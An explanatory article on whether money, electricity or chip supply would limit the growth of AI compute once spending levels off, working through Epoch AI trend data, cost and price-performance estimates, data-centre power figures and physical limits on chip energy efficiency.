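# What would limit AI compute after spending stops rising: money, electricity or chips

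## How compute growth divides into money, electricity and chips

Compute is the computing work used to train and run AI models. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and rate hardware by operations per second (FLOP/s). Most compute now comes from AI accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The compute that goes into notable AI models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes most of that growth to rising spending. Spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Once it levels off, compute growth will depend on whether money, electricity or chip production is scarcest.

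Researchers usually state these growth rates as yearly multiples, so 5× means five times as much after a year and 1.4× means 40% more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (the largest of their day) has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5× a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI finds the change statistically insignificant and suggests that it may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

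Adding up chips of different makes requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The useful work a chip does also depends on memory, networking and software, which peak rates don't measure. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year while peak compute grew 2.6×.

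### Three ways to write the same sum

The compute that buyers add in any period splits into two factors in three ways, all of them true at once:

- compute added = dollars spent × compute per dollar
- compute added = watts drawn × compute per watt
- compute added = accelerators bought × compute per accelerator

One batch of chips is enough to check this. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100-line chips in the third quarter of 2024, at roughly $25,000 each, with each chip drawing up to 700 watts. The batch therefore cost about $19.8 billion and needed up to 554 megawatts, before counting servers and cooling. Multiplying the chips by one H100-equivalent each, the power by 1.43 per kilowatt, or the money by 40 per million dollars gives the same total of about 791,000 H100-equivalents.

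These ratios vary by chip. In the same database's figures for the following quarter, Google's TPU v6e provided 0.93 H100-equivalents per chip, 2.4 per kilowatt and about 230 per million dollars. Google pays its manufacturing partners' price, which is far below Nvidia's. A buyer short of chips would prefer the H100, and one short of power or money would prefer the TPU.

The same splits apply to whole machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fits growth rates to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5× a year.

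| Input | Growth of the input, per year | Growth of compute per unit of it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost (after inflation) | 1.9× | about 1.3× | 2.5× |
| Electric power | 2.0× | 1.34× | 2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.6× | 2.6× |

The 1.3× for money is 2.5 divided by 1.9. Pilz and colleagues fitted the other rates separately, which is why the products differ in the decimals. Their sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost 90% of the time, so the growth rates are more reliable than the estimated price of any single system.

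### The binding limit and what remains after a plateau

These identities hold by definition for every chip sold, whichever input was short, so growth rates alone cannot show what limited the total. Identifying the limit also requires knowing how much of each input buyers could have obtained. Multiplying the available dollars by compute per dollar gives one ceiling on the compute buyers can add. The same calculation for watts and accelerators gives two more, and the lowest of the three is the limit.

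The binding limit is the input that allows the least compute. Buyers cannot get more of it, and more of the other inputs would not give them more compute. If chips are the binding limit and every developer raises its budget, they bid up the price of the same chips. Compute still equals spending times compute per dollar, but lower compute per dollar offsets the higher spending.

The residual growth rate is the yearly growth in compute that remains after spending stops rising. It equals the growth of the input that limits compute times the growth of compute per unit of that input. If money is the limit and spending is flat, the first factor is 1, so compute grows only as fast as compute per dollar. If electricity or chips are the limit, the first factor can stay above 1 because power companies and chip factories may keep expanding. For example, if data centres could draw 20% more power each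 year and efficiency kept improving at the 1.34× rate in the table, compute could grow by 1.2 × 1.34, or about 1.6×, a year. The input with the lowest ceiling limits compute today, but one with a higher ceiling can become the limit later if its ceiling rises more slowly.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that own most of the world's AI compute, raised their cash capital spending by about 70% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's fit to their financial filings. Over roughly the same period, price-performance, the computing capacity that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, improved by 49% a year, as Epoch AI calculated from chip sales and prices. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, the observed annual growth factor for the compute of chips sold. If spending were flat, the compute added each year would grow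 by a factor of only 1.49, doubling every 21 months instead of every nine. On a logarithmic scale, rising spending accounts for 57% of the growth and better price-performance for 43%.

The data are too rough to support so close a match. Capital spending includes buildings, power equipment and projects unrelated to AI, while the price-performance figure covers only chips. The 90% interval for price-performance runs from 1.36× to 1.66×, which would put the product of spending growth and price-performance growth between 2.3× and 2.8×. The filings are also in current dollars and the price-performance figure is not, but this makes little difference. In current dollars, price-performance grew 45% a year, which gives a product just under 2.5×.

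Spending on the chips themselves gives a more direct check. The quarterly estimates behind Epoch AI's figure add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.63, so capital spending is a fair stand-in. Single years can differ greatly from the trend, however. A dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance than a dollar spent in 2024, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. Combined with the rise in spending, that means the total performance bought grew about 3.1× that year. The 1.49× is an average over such jumps, so if spending stopped rising just after one, compute could grow much more slowly at first.

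### One run, a year's additions, the installed stock

"AI compute" can mean the work done in a training run, measured in FLOP, the capacity that buyers acquire in a year (annual additions), or all the capacity in operation (the installed stock). The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, given a lag of one or two quarters between sale and start-up. Annual additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024, while the installed stock tripled.

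A spending plateau directly affects the amount of compute added each year. The total stock would keep growing for years under flat spending, since each year's chips join those already in service. A developer can also make its training runs grow faster than world supply by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year through 2025, compared with 3× for the world. If two developers with a combined 20% share kept growing that much faster than the world, Epoch AI calculates, they would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% of all AI compute within five. Late in 2026 the leaders were still pulling ahead. Epoch AI put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4× a year and OpenAI's at 3×. A share cannot pass 100%, so the growth of the largest runs must eventually fall back towards that of total supply.

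A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by peak performance per chip, the length of the run and utilisation (the fraction of peak performance that the chips achieve in practice). xAI's Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, had 200,000 chips and a peak of 2.0×10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume, it would need 72 days to perform 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

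Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor in training compute for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, performance per chip 1.41× and run length 1.53×. Multiplied together, these give 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× from a direct fit to training compute for the same models. The two figures differ because developers do not disclose every factor for every model. Among the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year. Utilisation seems to have risen about 1.1× a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models. In logarithmic terms, extra chips supplied about two fifths of the growth, longer runs a third and better chips about a quarter.

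Run length is the factor closest to its limit. A developer that fixes its algorithms and hardware when a run starts misses every improvement made during the run. Suppose that algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g* and that the model must be ready on a given date. A run of length *T* has to start *T* earlier, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−*gT*), so its effective compute is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. With algorithms improving 3× a year and chip performance per dollar improving 1.35× a year, *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), about 1.4 per year, and the best run lasts 8.6 months.

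Epoch AI gives the same central figure, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Using data from 38 models, it finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. This trend would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit. At 6× a year, the formula gives less than six months.

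When training runs stop getting longer, compute growth of 5× a year falls to about 3.6× if nothing else changes. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites, but both require more chips at once, and so more money and power. After spending plateaus, longer runs and larger shares of world supply could keep the biggest runs growing faster than the residual rate for only a few years.

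### The 2022 forecast

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, predicted well before the present boom that growth in training compute would slow. It gave three reasons, which were the cost of training, the supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors on one model, but did not include electricity. OpenAI researchers had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5× a year. On that trend, a single run would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025, and would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead.

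As Lohn and Musser expected, the 3.4-month doubling ended but compute kept growing at a lower rate. In Epoch AI's model database, GPT-3 (2020) took 3.1×10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1×10²⁵ and Grok 4 (2025) took 5×10²⁶, or growth of about 4.2× a year over the five years. An early Epoch AI analysis cited their argument and extended it, concluding that the doubling time of compute should become substantially longer than 20 months once budgets grow only as fast as the economy. Price-performance has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, doubling about every 21 months, so the money limit currently looks a little looser than that analysis expected.

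## The case that money is the limit

The argument that money will limit AI compute begins with the price of training systems, the clusters of chips that frontier developers use to train their largest models. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) compared three generations of these systems.

| Year | Model or site | Chips | Peak FLOP/s (16-bit) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
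| 2022 | GPT-4 | about 24,000 A100s | 7.2×10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | Grok 3, GPT-4.5 | about 100,000 H100s | 1.0×10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1×10²¹ | $22–28 billion |

Peak speed grew just over 150-fold in four years. Nesov rounds this up to 160-fold, or 3.55× a year. The price of a system, taken at the middle of each cost range, grew about 2.35× a year between 2024 and 2026. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 price borderline plausible, but he thinks nobody will pay the 2030 price unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

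Once budgets stop rising, compute can grow only through better performance per dollar. By Nesov's figures, an H100 in a finished system cost about $45,000 and performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, while a Blackwell costs about $55,000 and performs 2.5×10¹⁵. A dollar therefore buys about twice as much compute after two years, or 1.42× as much each year. Growth in the compute of training systems would fall from 3.55× a year to roughly 1.4×.

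Nesov describes growth of 1.4× a year as 3.7 times slower than 3.55×, based on the ratio of their logarithms (ln 3.55 ÷ ln 1.4). A tenfold increase that now takes 1.8 years would take 6.8. If developers do build the $140 billion systems, compute will grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028 (3.55⁶). At 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22.6 years (ln 2000 ÷ ln 1.4), until around 2050.

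Nesov's arithmetic holds, apart from one mismatch. Multiplying cost growth of 2.35× a year by price-performance growth of 1.42× gives compute growth of 3.3×, which fits 2024–2026 but is below the 3.55× for the whole period. Using 3.3× for the last step gives a 2028 system of 1.2×10²² FLOP/s, compared with Nesov's 1.5×10²². The wide cost ranges matter more. An increase from $5 billion to $22 billion in two years is growth of 2.1× a year, while an increase from $4 billion to $28 billion is 2.6×. If those rates continued, the 2030 system could cost anywhere from about $430 billion to $1.4 trillion.

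### How much depends on the ceiling

Nesov based his ceiling on what large technology companies earn and spend. In replies to commenters, he estimated that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world brings in around $100 billion a year, and that the hyperscalers could each afford about $80 billion a year in capital spending. Nvidia renews its hardware roughly every two years, so a company can spend two years of that budget, or $160 billion, on a single system. He added that if AI became much better, its market would be a portion of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year. The argument therefore applies only if AI stays useful without replacing much paid work.

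The $80 billion benchmark quickly became outdated, since the hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% a year up to early 2026. But when costs climb 2.35× a year, doubling the spending ceiling delays the plateau by only ten months, and raising it tenfold delays it by only 2.7 years. Slower cost growth would also delay it. At the 1.9× a year that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading systems, the cost of such a system would rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion after 2.7 years instead of two, and to $770 billion after 5.3 years instead of four. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, which covers the same research, puts the cost at up to $200 billion within a few years.

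Forecasts of an affordability limit also depend on whether they count the cost of a training run or of the whole system. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when the compute for one training run would cost $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extending the trend in run costs gave 2032, and allowing for slower growth gave 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. These estimates include only the share of the hardware's cost that a run uses up, assuming that owners replace chips after two years. By that method, a run of three and a half months on Nesov's $140 billion system would cost about $20 billion, and a $233 billion run would need a system worth $1.6 trillion. Someone has to pay for the whole system before the first run can start, so the price of systems reaches $233 billion years earlier than the price of runs.

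So far the largest sites have kept to Nesov's trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site in November 2026, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with the roughly 1.1 million Nesov expected at Abilene. The next step looks harder, because his 2028 system would equal about 15 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Larger sites may open later that year, and a developer can train across several sites. In 2025, Nesov thought a 2-gigawatt site was likelier for 2028 than the 5 gigawatts on trend, and expected 5-gigawatt sites between 2029 and 2031.

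Nesov also softened the assumption of flat budgets, after an exchange with a critic who started from chip supply. The largest telecoms projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and a quarter of a century later the hyperscalers were spending three to four times as much a year. If AI companies grow in the same way, he reasoned, a 2050 training system might cost $840 billion, six times as much as the 2028 one. At 1.4× a year, a sixfold budget is equivalent to about five years of progress, which brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to 2045. Combined growth would be about 1.55× a year. He predicted that the path would be uneven, with bankruptcies in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base.

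### How fast a dollar of chips improves

Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance improves 49% a year covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and uses sales from the first quarter of 2023 to the last of 2025. For each quarter it divides the performance of all the chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

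A chip therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it, so a cheap chip that few companies buy hardly affects the result. Epoch AI measures performance as Total Processing Performance, a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit ones, and both give the same score. The price is what buyers were paying for the accelerator card or module, without the server, when the chip began to ship in volume. Each chip keeps that price except the H100, which falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI then uses consumer price inflation to convert all prices to late-2025 dollars.

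On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6×10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4×10¹² at the end of 2025. The 49% a year comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly values, which do not lie close to the line. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to one chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips went from a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to nearly four fifths a year later. The two main Blackwell models, the GB200 and GB300, give 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price.

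Over so short a period, the estimated growth rate depends on the method. Price-performance grew 2.5-fold in the eleven quarters from the first to the last, or 40% a year, which is almost exactly Nesov's rate. The fitted line is steeper because price-performance dipped in mid-2023, when buyers shifted spending to the H100 from chips that gave more performance per dollar, and the dip lowers the early part of the line.

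Longer series mostly give lower rates of improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs used in milestone machine-learning work. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for machine-learning accelerators, which is the 1.39× a year that Nesov quotes. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) covers only leading data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) still put the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years and described Blackwell as continuing that pattern.

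| Chips | Price counted | Growth per year | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | GPU | 1.33× | 27 |
| 26 of these used in machine learning | GPU | 1.40× | 23 |
| 33 machine-learning accelerators, 2010–2023 | release price, or rental price less a 40% margin | 1.39× | 23 |
| Leading data-centre GPUs, to 2024 | one eighth of an eight-GPU server | 1.30× | 29 |
| 24 accelerators by sales, 2023–2025 | card or module | 1.49× | 19 |

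These rates are not far apart statistically, since the 95% interval for the 26 machine-learning GPUs (1.25× to 1.57×) includes the 2023–2025 figure. Part of the remaining gap comes from the periods covered. The three-year series stops just after Blackwell's arrival, so it includes the jump but not any lull that may follow, while the fifteen-year series averages over many such cycles.

Number format accounts for another part. The two older studies measure speed in 32-bit arithmetic, so they miss the tensor cores, which perform most of the computation in modern AI. These circuits multiply blocks of low-precision numbers at once. In a later comment under *Trends in GPU price-performance* on the Alignment Forum, one of its authors wrote that 32-bit speed was the wrong thing to look at in modern machine learning and that the team had known it. The choice of format can reverse a ranking. In Epoch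 AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, was the best buy in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 4-bit arithmetic Nvidia's RTX 4090 gave about ten times as many operations per dollar.

The estimates also use different prices. The 30% estimate divides the cost of an eight-GPU server by eight, Epoch AI explains, so it includes what the processors and connections around the chips cost in each generation. The 49% estimate leaves those out and mixes Nvidia's selling prices with the lower prices that Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much performance as one spent on a GB300.

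This makes the TPU look better than it is, but it has not inflated the growth rate. In the same table, performance per dollar spent on Nvidia's chips rose 2.8-fold from early 2023 to late 2025, or 46% a year. The effect could matter more in future, because buyers who switch from Nvidia to their own chips will cause a one-time increase in average performance per dollar even if the chips don't improve.

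All of these figures use peak speed. Machine-learning training achieves between 20% and 70% of the peak, according to the 2023 study, partly because chips wait for data from memory. Memory capacity and bandwidth had been doubling about every four years, against 2.3 years for computing speed, so growth in peak speed may overstate the gain in useful work. Recent figures for running AI agents suggest the opposite, since capacity grew faster than peak compute, but they cover only one year and one kind of work. The longer record suggests that memory persistently limits that gain.

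### What the price of a chip leaves out

A chip needs a server, a network, a building and a power supply before it can do any work. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a long-run series that Our World in Data publishes from Epoch AI's data, counts only purchase prices, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost of a site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A later model, summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, puts the cost at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by analysts at the research firm Bernstein that mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third of the total, including about 6% for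 generators and turbines and 5% for transformers.

Electricity itself costs little by comparison. Epoch AI's model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that run at 71% of capacity on average, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. A one-gigawatt site would then pay about $0.6 billion a year for power, out of a total annual cost of $8.5 billion. How long the servers last matters far more, since the total annual cost is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

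Nesov priced the 2026 system, about a gigawatt, at roughly $25 billion. If these costs bring it to $38–44 billion and growth stays the same, the cost of a system would reach any given ceiling six to eight months sooner. He later made a similar correction, estimating that a 5-gigawatt build would need $140 billion of computing hardware and $60 billion of other infrastructure. He expected some of the increase to reverse in the 2030s. New chips now need so much more power and cooling per rack that old buildings are mostly unusable for them. Once those requirements stop changing, owners can keep the buildings and replace only the hardware, and the same budget might then support 10 gigawatts.

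The effect on the growth rate is smaller. Nesov cites a breakdown by the consultancy SemiAnalysis in which Nvidia's chips account for $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion total cost of a gigawatt. Suppose chips improve 1.49× a year per dollar, the other $28 billion per gigawatt stays the same, and each watt supports 1.34× more compute a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues found. After a year, compute that had cost $50 billion would cost about 22/1.49 + 28/1.34, or $35.7 billion, so compute per dollar for the whole site would improve roughly 1.40×. In later years the slower-improving part would make up more of the cost, and the combined rate would fall towards 1.34×.

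### The end of gains from lower precision

Much of the past improvement came from using fewer bits per number, a change that chip designers cannot repeat many more times. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can do more operations in the same area, and neural networks tolerate the loss of accuracy well. Common AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The 2023 study found that, compared with their own speeds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, accelerators ran on average about 8 times faster in 16-bit formats, 13 times faster in 8-bit and 18 times faster in 4-bit. Tensor cores account for part of this, since 8-bit numbers are only four times shorter than 32-bit ones. At the ordinary pace of one doubling every 2.3 years, a 13-fold gain would take eight and a half years.

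The gains from shorter number formats have been shrinking. Going from 8 bits to 4 added a factor of only 1.4 on average, and a 4-bit number can take just 16 values, so further cuts soon destroy information that a model needs. Training usually requires more precision than running a finished model. Epoch AI judges in its 2026 overview that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that the formats have little or no room left to shrink. If the work that still uses 8-bit numbers moved to 4-bit, the gain would be between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on the chip. That would be a one-time gain, equal to one or two years of growth at 1.4× a year.

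Without new number formats, improvement has to come from more transistors and better designs. Epoch AI finds that accelerators have become 36% faster each year in 16-bit arithmetic, with a similar trend in 32-bit. In the older studies, price-performance for a fixed format improved by 1.3× to 1.4× a year. These rates exclude the gains from lower precision, so they are a better guide to a long plateau in spending than rates that include them.

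This problem should have only a small effect on the 49% a year, because multiplying operations by bits cancels the benefit of shorter numbers. Epoch AI's hardware table lists the same 16-bit speed, 2.5×10¹⁵ operations a second, for the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, yet the GB300 scores 32% higher per dollar. The improvement must therefore come from a faster low-precision format, and designers can make such gains only while there is a format left to speed up. If the GB300 gave no more per dollar than the GB200, the same fit to the quarterly figures would yield 43% a year, and the growth between the endpoints would fall from 40% a year to 33%.

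Two other things could slow the improvement in price-performance. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside the processor, had risen from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63%, and memory has improved more slowly than processors. Projecting the trend forward also assumes that chip-makers will keep raising their research budgets after their sales stop growing. If price-performance improves 1.35× a year, in the middle of the fixed-format range, a developer with a flat budget would need 25 years to repeat the 2,000-fold growth of 2022–2028.

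## The case that electricity is the limit

A flat budget buys more compute each year because chips improve, but the new chips need power. A data centre's grid connection and any on-site generators fix how many megawatts its chips, servers and cooling can share. Once they use all of that power, the owner can add compute only by finding more power or getting more work from each watt.

### Turning gigawatts into compute

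About 40% of a site's power reaches the AI chips, according to *AI energy use*, Epoch AI's index of its research on the subject. The rest runs cooling and the other equipment in and around the servers. A one-gigawatt site therefore has about 400 megawatts for chips, enough for about 570,000 H100s at 700 watts each. Nvidia's newer B200, a Blackwell chip, draws about 1,000 watts and does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s. The same site could run 400,000 B200s, or about a million H100-equivalents.

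Real sites come close to this. OpenAI's site at Abilene will draw 1.2 gigawatts at peak load, according to the Works in Progress essay *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Epoch AI expected the site to reach a million H100-equivalents in November 2026.

Analysts often quote IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a site's total power by multiplying its IT power by about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners, unless Epoch AI has better evidence about the site. The table divides Epoch AI's compute estimates by its IT power estimates.

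| Site | Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | planned, 2028 | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | 0.9 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1.0 million | 1.2 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | November 2026 | 946 MW | 1.5 million | 1.6 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | planned, 2028 | 1,632 MW | 3.7 million | 2.3 |

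Hyperion should have 15% less power than New Carlisle but more than twice the compute, because its chips do more computation per watt. That difference in compute is larger than the likely error in Epoch AI's estimates of a site's IT power, which it reckons are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The rankings by power and by compute already differed in November 2026, when New Carlisle had the most power of any site Epoch AI tracks, at 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 had the most compute.

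### More compute from the same power

An owner who cannot get more power can still add compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. xAI's first Colossus has about 276,000 H100-equivalents on 352 megawatts, according to *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's data. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the same power would support about 400,000 if the 352 megawatts include cooling and about 560,000 if they do not.

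The same calculation works for the whole world. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, or roughly 0.67 per kilowatt of total power, compared with 1.1 at Colossus 2 including its cooling. Refitting all 30 gigawatts to match Colossus 2 would give 34 million H100-equivalents, or 70% more, without any new power stations.

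Most old data centers cannot support the new racks, so refitting one usually takes more than swapping chips. But the grid connection keeps its value, and the owner can rebuild the hall around it.

Suppose a site replaces a fifth of its chips every year and new chips' compute per watt improves 1.35× a year. Each new batch is then 4.5 times as efficient as the five-year-old batch it replaces, and the site's total compute grows 1.35× a year. Replacing all the chips every two years would give the site 45% more compute at any moment, because its chips would be younger on average, but compute would grow no faster. It would also take two and a half times as many chips. An owner with plenty of money and little power might do that to gain about a year of growth.

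### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI has published inconsistent estimates of how quickly leading AI chips become more energy-efficient. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported that efficiency doubled every two years, which is consistent with 40% a year. The chips at the top of its list were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1×10¹² operations a second per watt, and the H100, at 1.4×10¹². Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 also gives 40% a year but puts the doubling time at 2.7 years, which would mean growth of 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles in 2.1 years.

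The 2.7-year doubling time probably comes from older data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites the same doubling time for processors in general since 2000 and for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic over about 15 years. The 40% figure is for 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. In the overview's own example, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is an improvement of 32% a year, which is between the other two rates.

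| What is measured | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1946–2000 | 1.59× | 1.5 years |
| Processors since 2000 | 1.29× | 2.7 years |
| GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic, about 15 years to 2023 | 1.29× | 2.7 years |
| Leading accelerators in 16-bit arithmetic, to 2024 | 1.40× | 2.1 years |
| A100 to B200, 2020–2024 | 1.32× | 2.5 years |
| Leading AI systems, 2019–2025 | 1.34× | 2.4 years |
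| Largest single site, since 2024 | about 1.43× | 1.9 years |

Over a ten-year plateau in spending, efficiency would rise 29-fold if it grew 1.40× a year and 13-fold if it grew 1.29× a year.

The last two rows describe whole installations. Pilz and colleagues measured the 1.34×. The 1.43× is calculated from two trends that Epoch AI fitted separately. The record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, or 3.28× a year, and the record for power doubles every ten months, or 2.30× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.43×. Both doubling times are rounded to the nearest month, and the rounding alone would allow anything from 1.26× to 1.63×, so this figure is too imprecise to settle the dispute between 29% and 40%.

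A site can improve faster than its chips for a while if its owner wastes less power. A site that cuts its total power from 1.4 times IT power to 1.2 times can run 17% more hardware on the same connection. Even perfect cooling would raise that gain to only 40%, and the gain happens only once. The share of IT power that reaches the chips could also rise, or it could fall if new systems need more memory and networking. Over decades, how fast a site improves depends on how fast its chips become more efficient.

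### The physical ceiling

Ho and colleagues estimated how far that efficiency can go for CMOS, the silicon transistor technology in almost all processors. They started from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum heat loss for erasing one bit of information: *k*T ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor that holds its state reliably needs at least ten times as much, and the chip also has to charge the wires between transistors. The energy for one operation is then

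E = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

Here Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches and N is the number of switches. The second term covers the wires, where C is the capacitance per metre, L the average wire length, W the number of wires charged and V the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues gave a range for each quantity in the best chip that could ever exist.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
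| Energy per switch (Q) | 3×10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire (C) | 2×10⁻¹¹ F | 2×10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation (W) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The estimates of N range from 30 to 3,000. The lower figure is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs around 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch at any time. The upper figure is higher because real chips have many transistors besides those in the multipliers. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, that is ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier would need. Applying a similar overhead to the 4-bit circuit, with no savings from idle transistors, gives 3,000.

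Some of the ranges assume changes that engineers have not yet achieved. The capacitance of wires has stayed at the top of its range for more than a decade, and voltages are now around 0.7 V. Ho and colleagues left out leakage, the current that escapes from idle transistors. Leakage would consume about 520 watts in an H100 with older, flat transistors, but modern fin-shaped ones reduce it to around a hundredth of a watt.

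Switching and wiring each use about 5×10⁻¹⁷ joules at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times, allowing for possible correlations between the quantities, and typically got 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They divided this by 16 to convert it to 16-bit arithmetic, because the circuitry of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number's length. That gives 2.9×10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times as many as an H100.

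They put the chance that gains will stop before that point at 50%. The standard deviation of their result is a factor of five, so the ceiling could plausibly be 40 or 1,000 times the H100. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, growth of 1.40× a year would reach the central estimate in 2038, and growth of 1.29× in 2043. A ceiling of 40 times could be reached as early as 2033.

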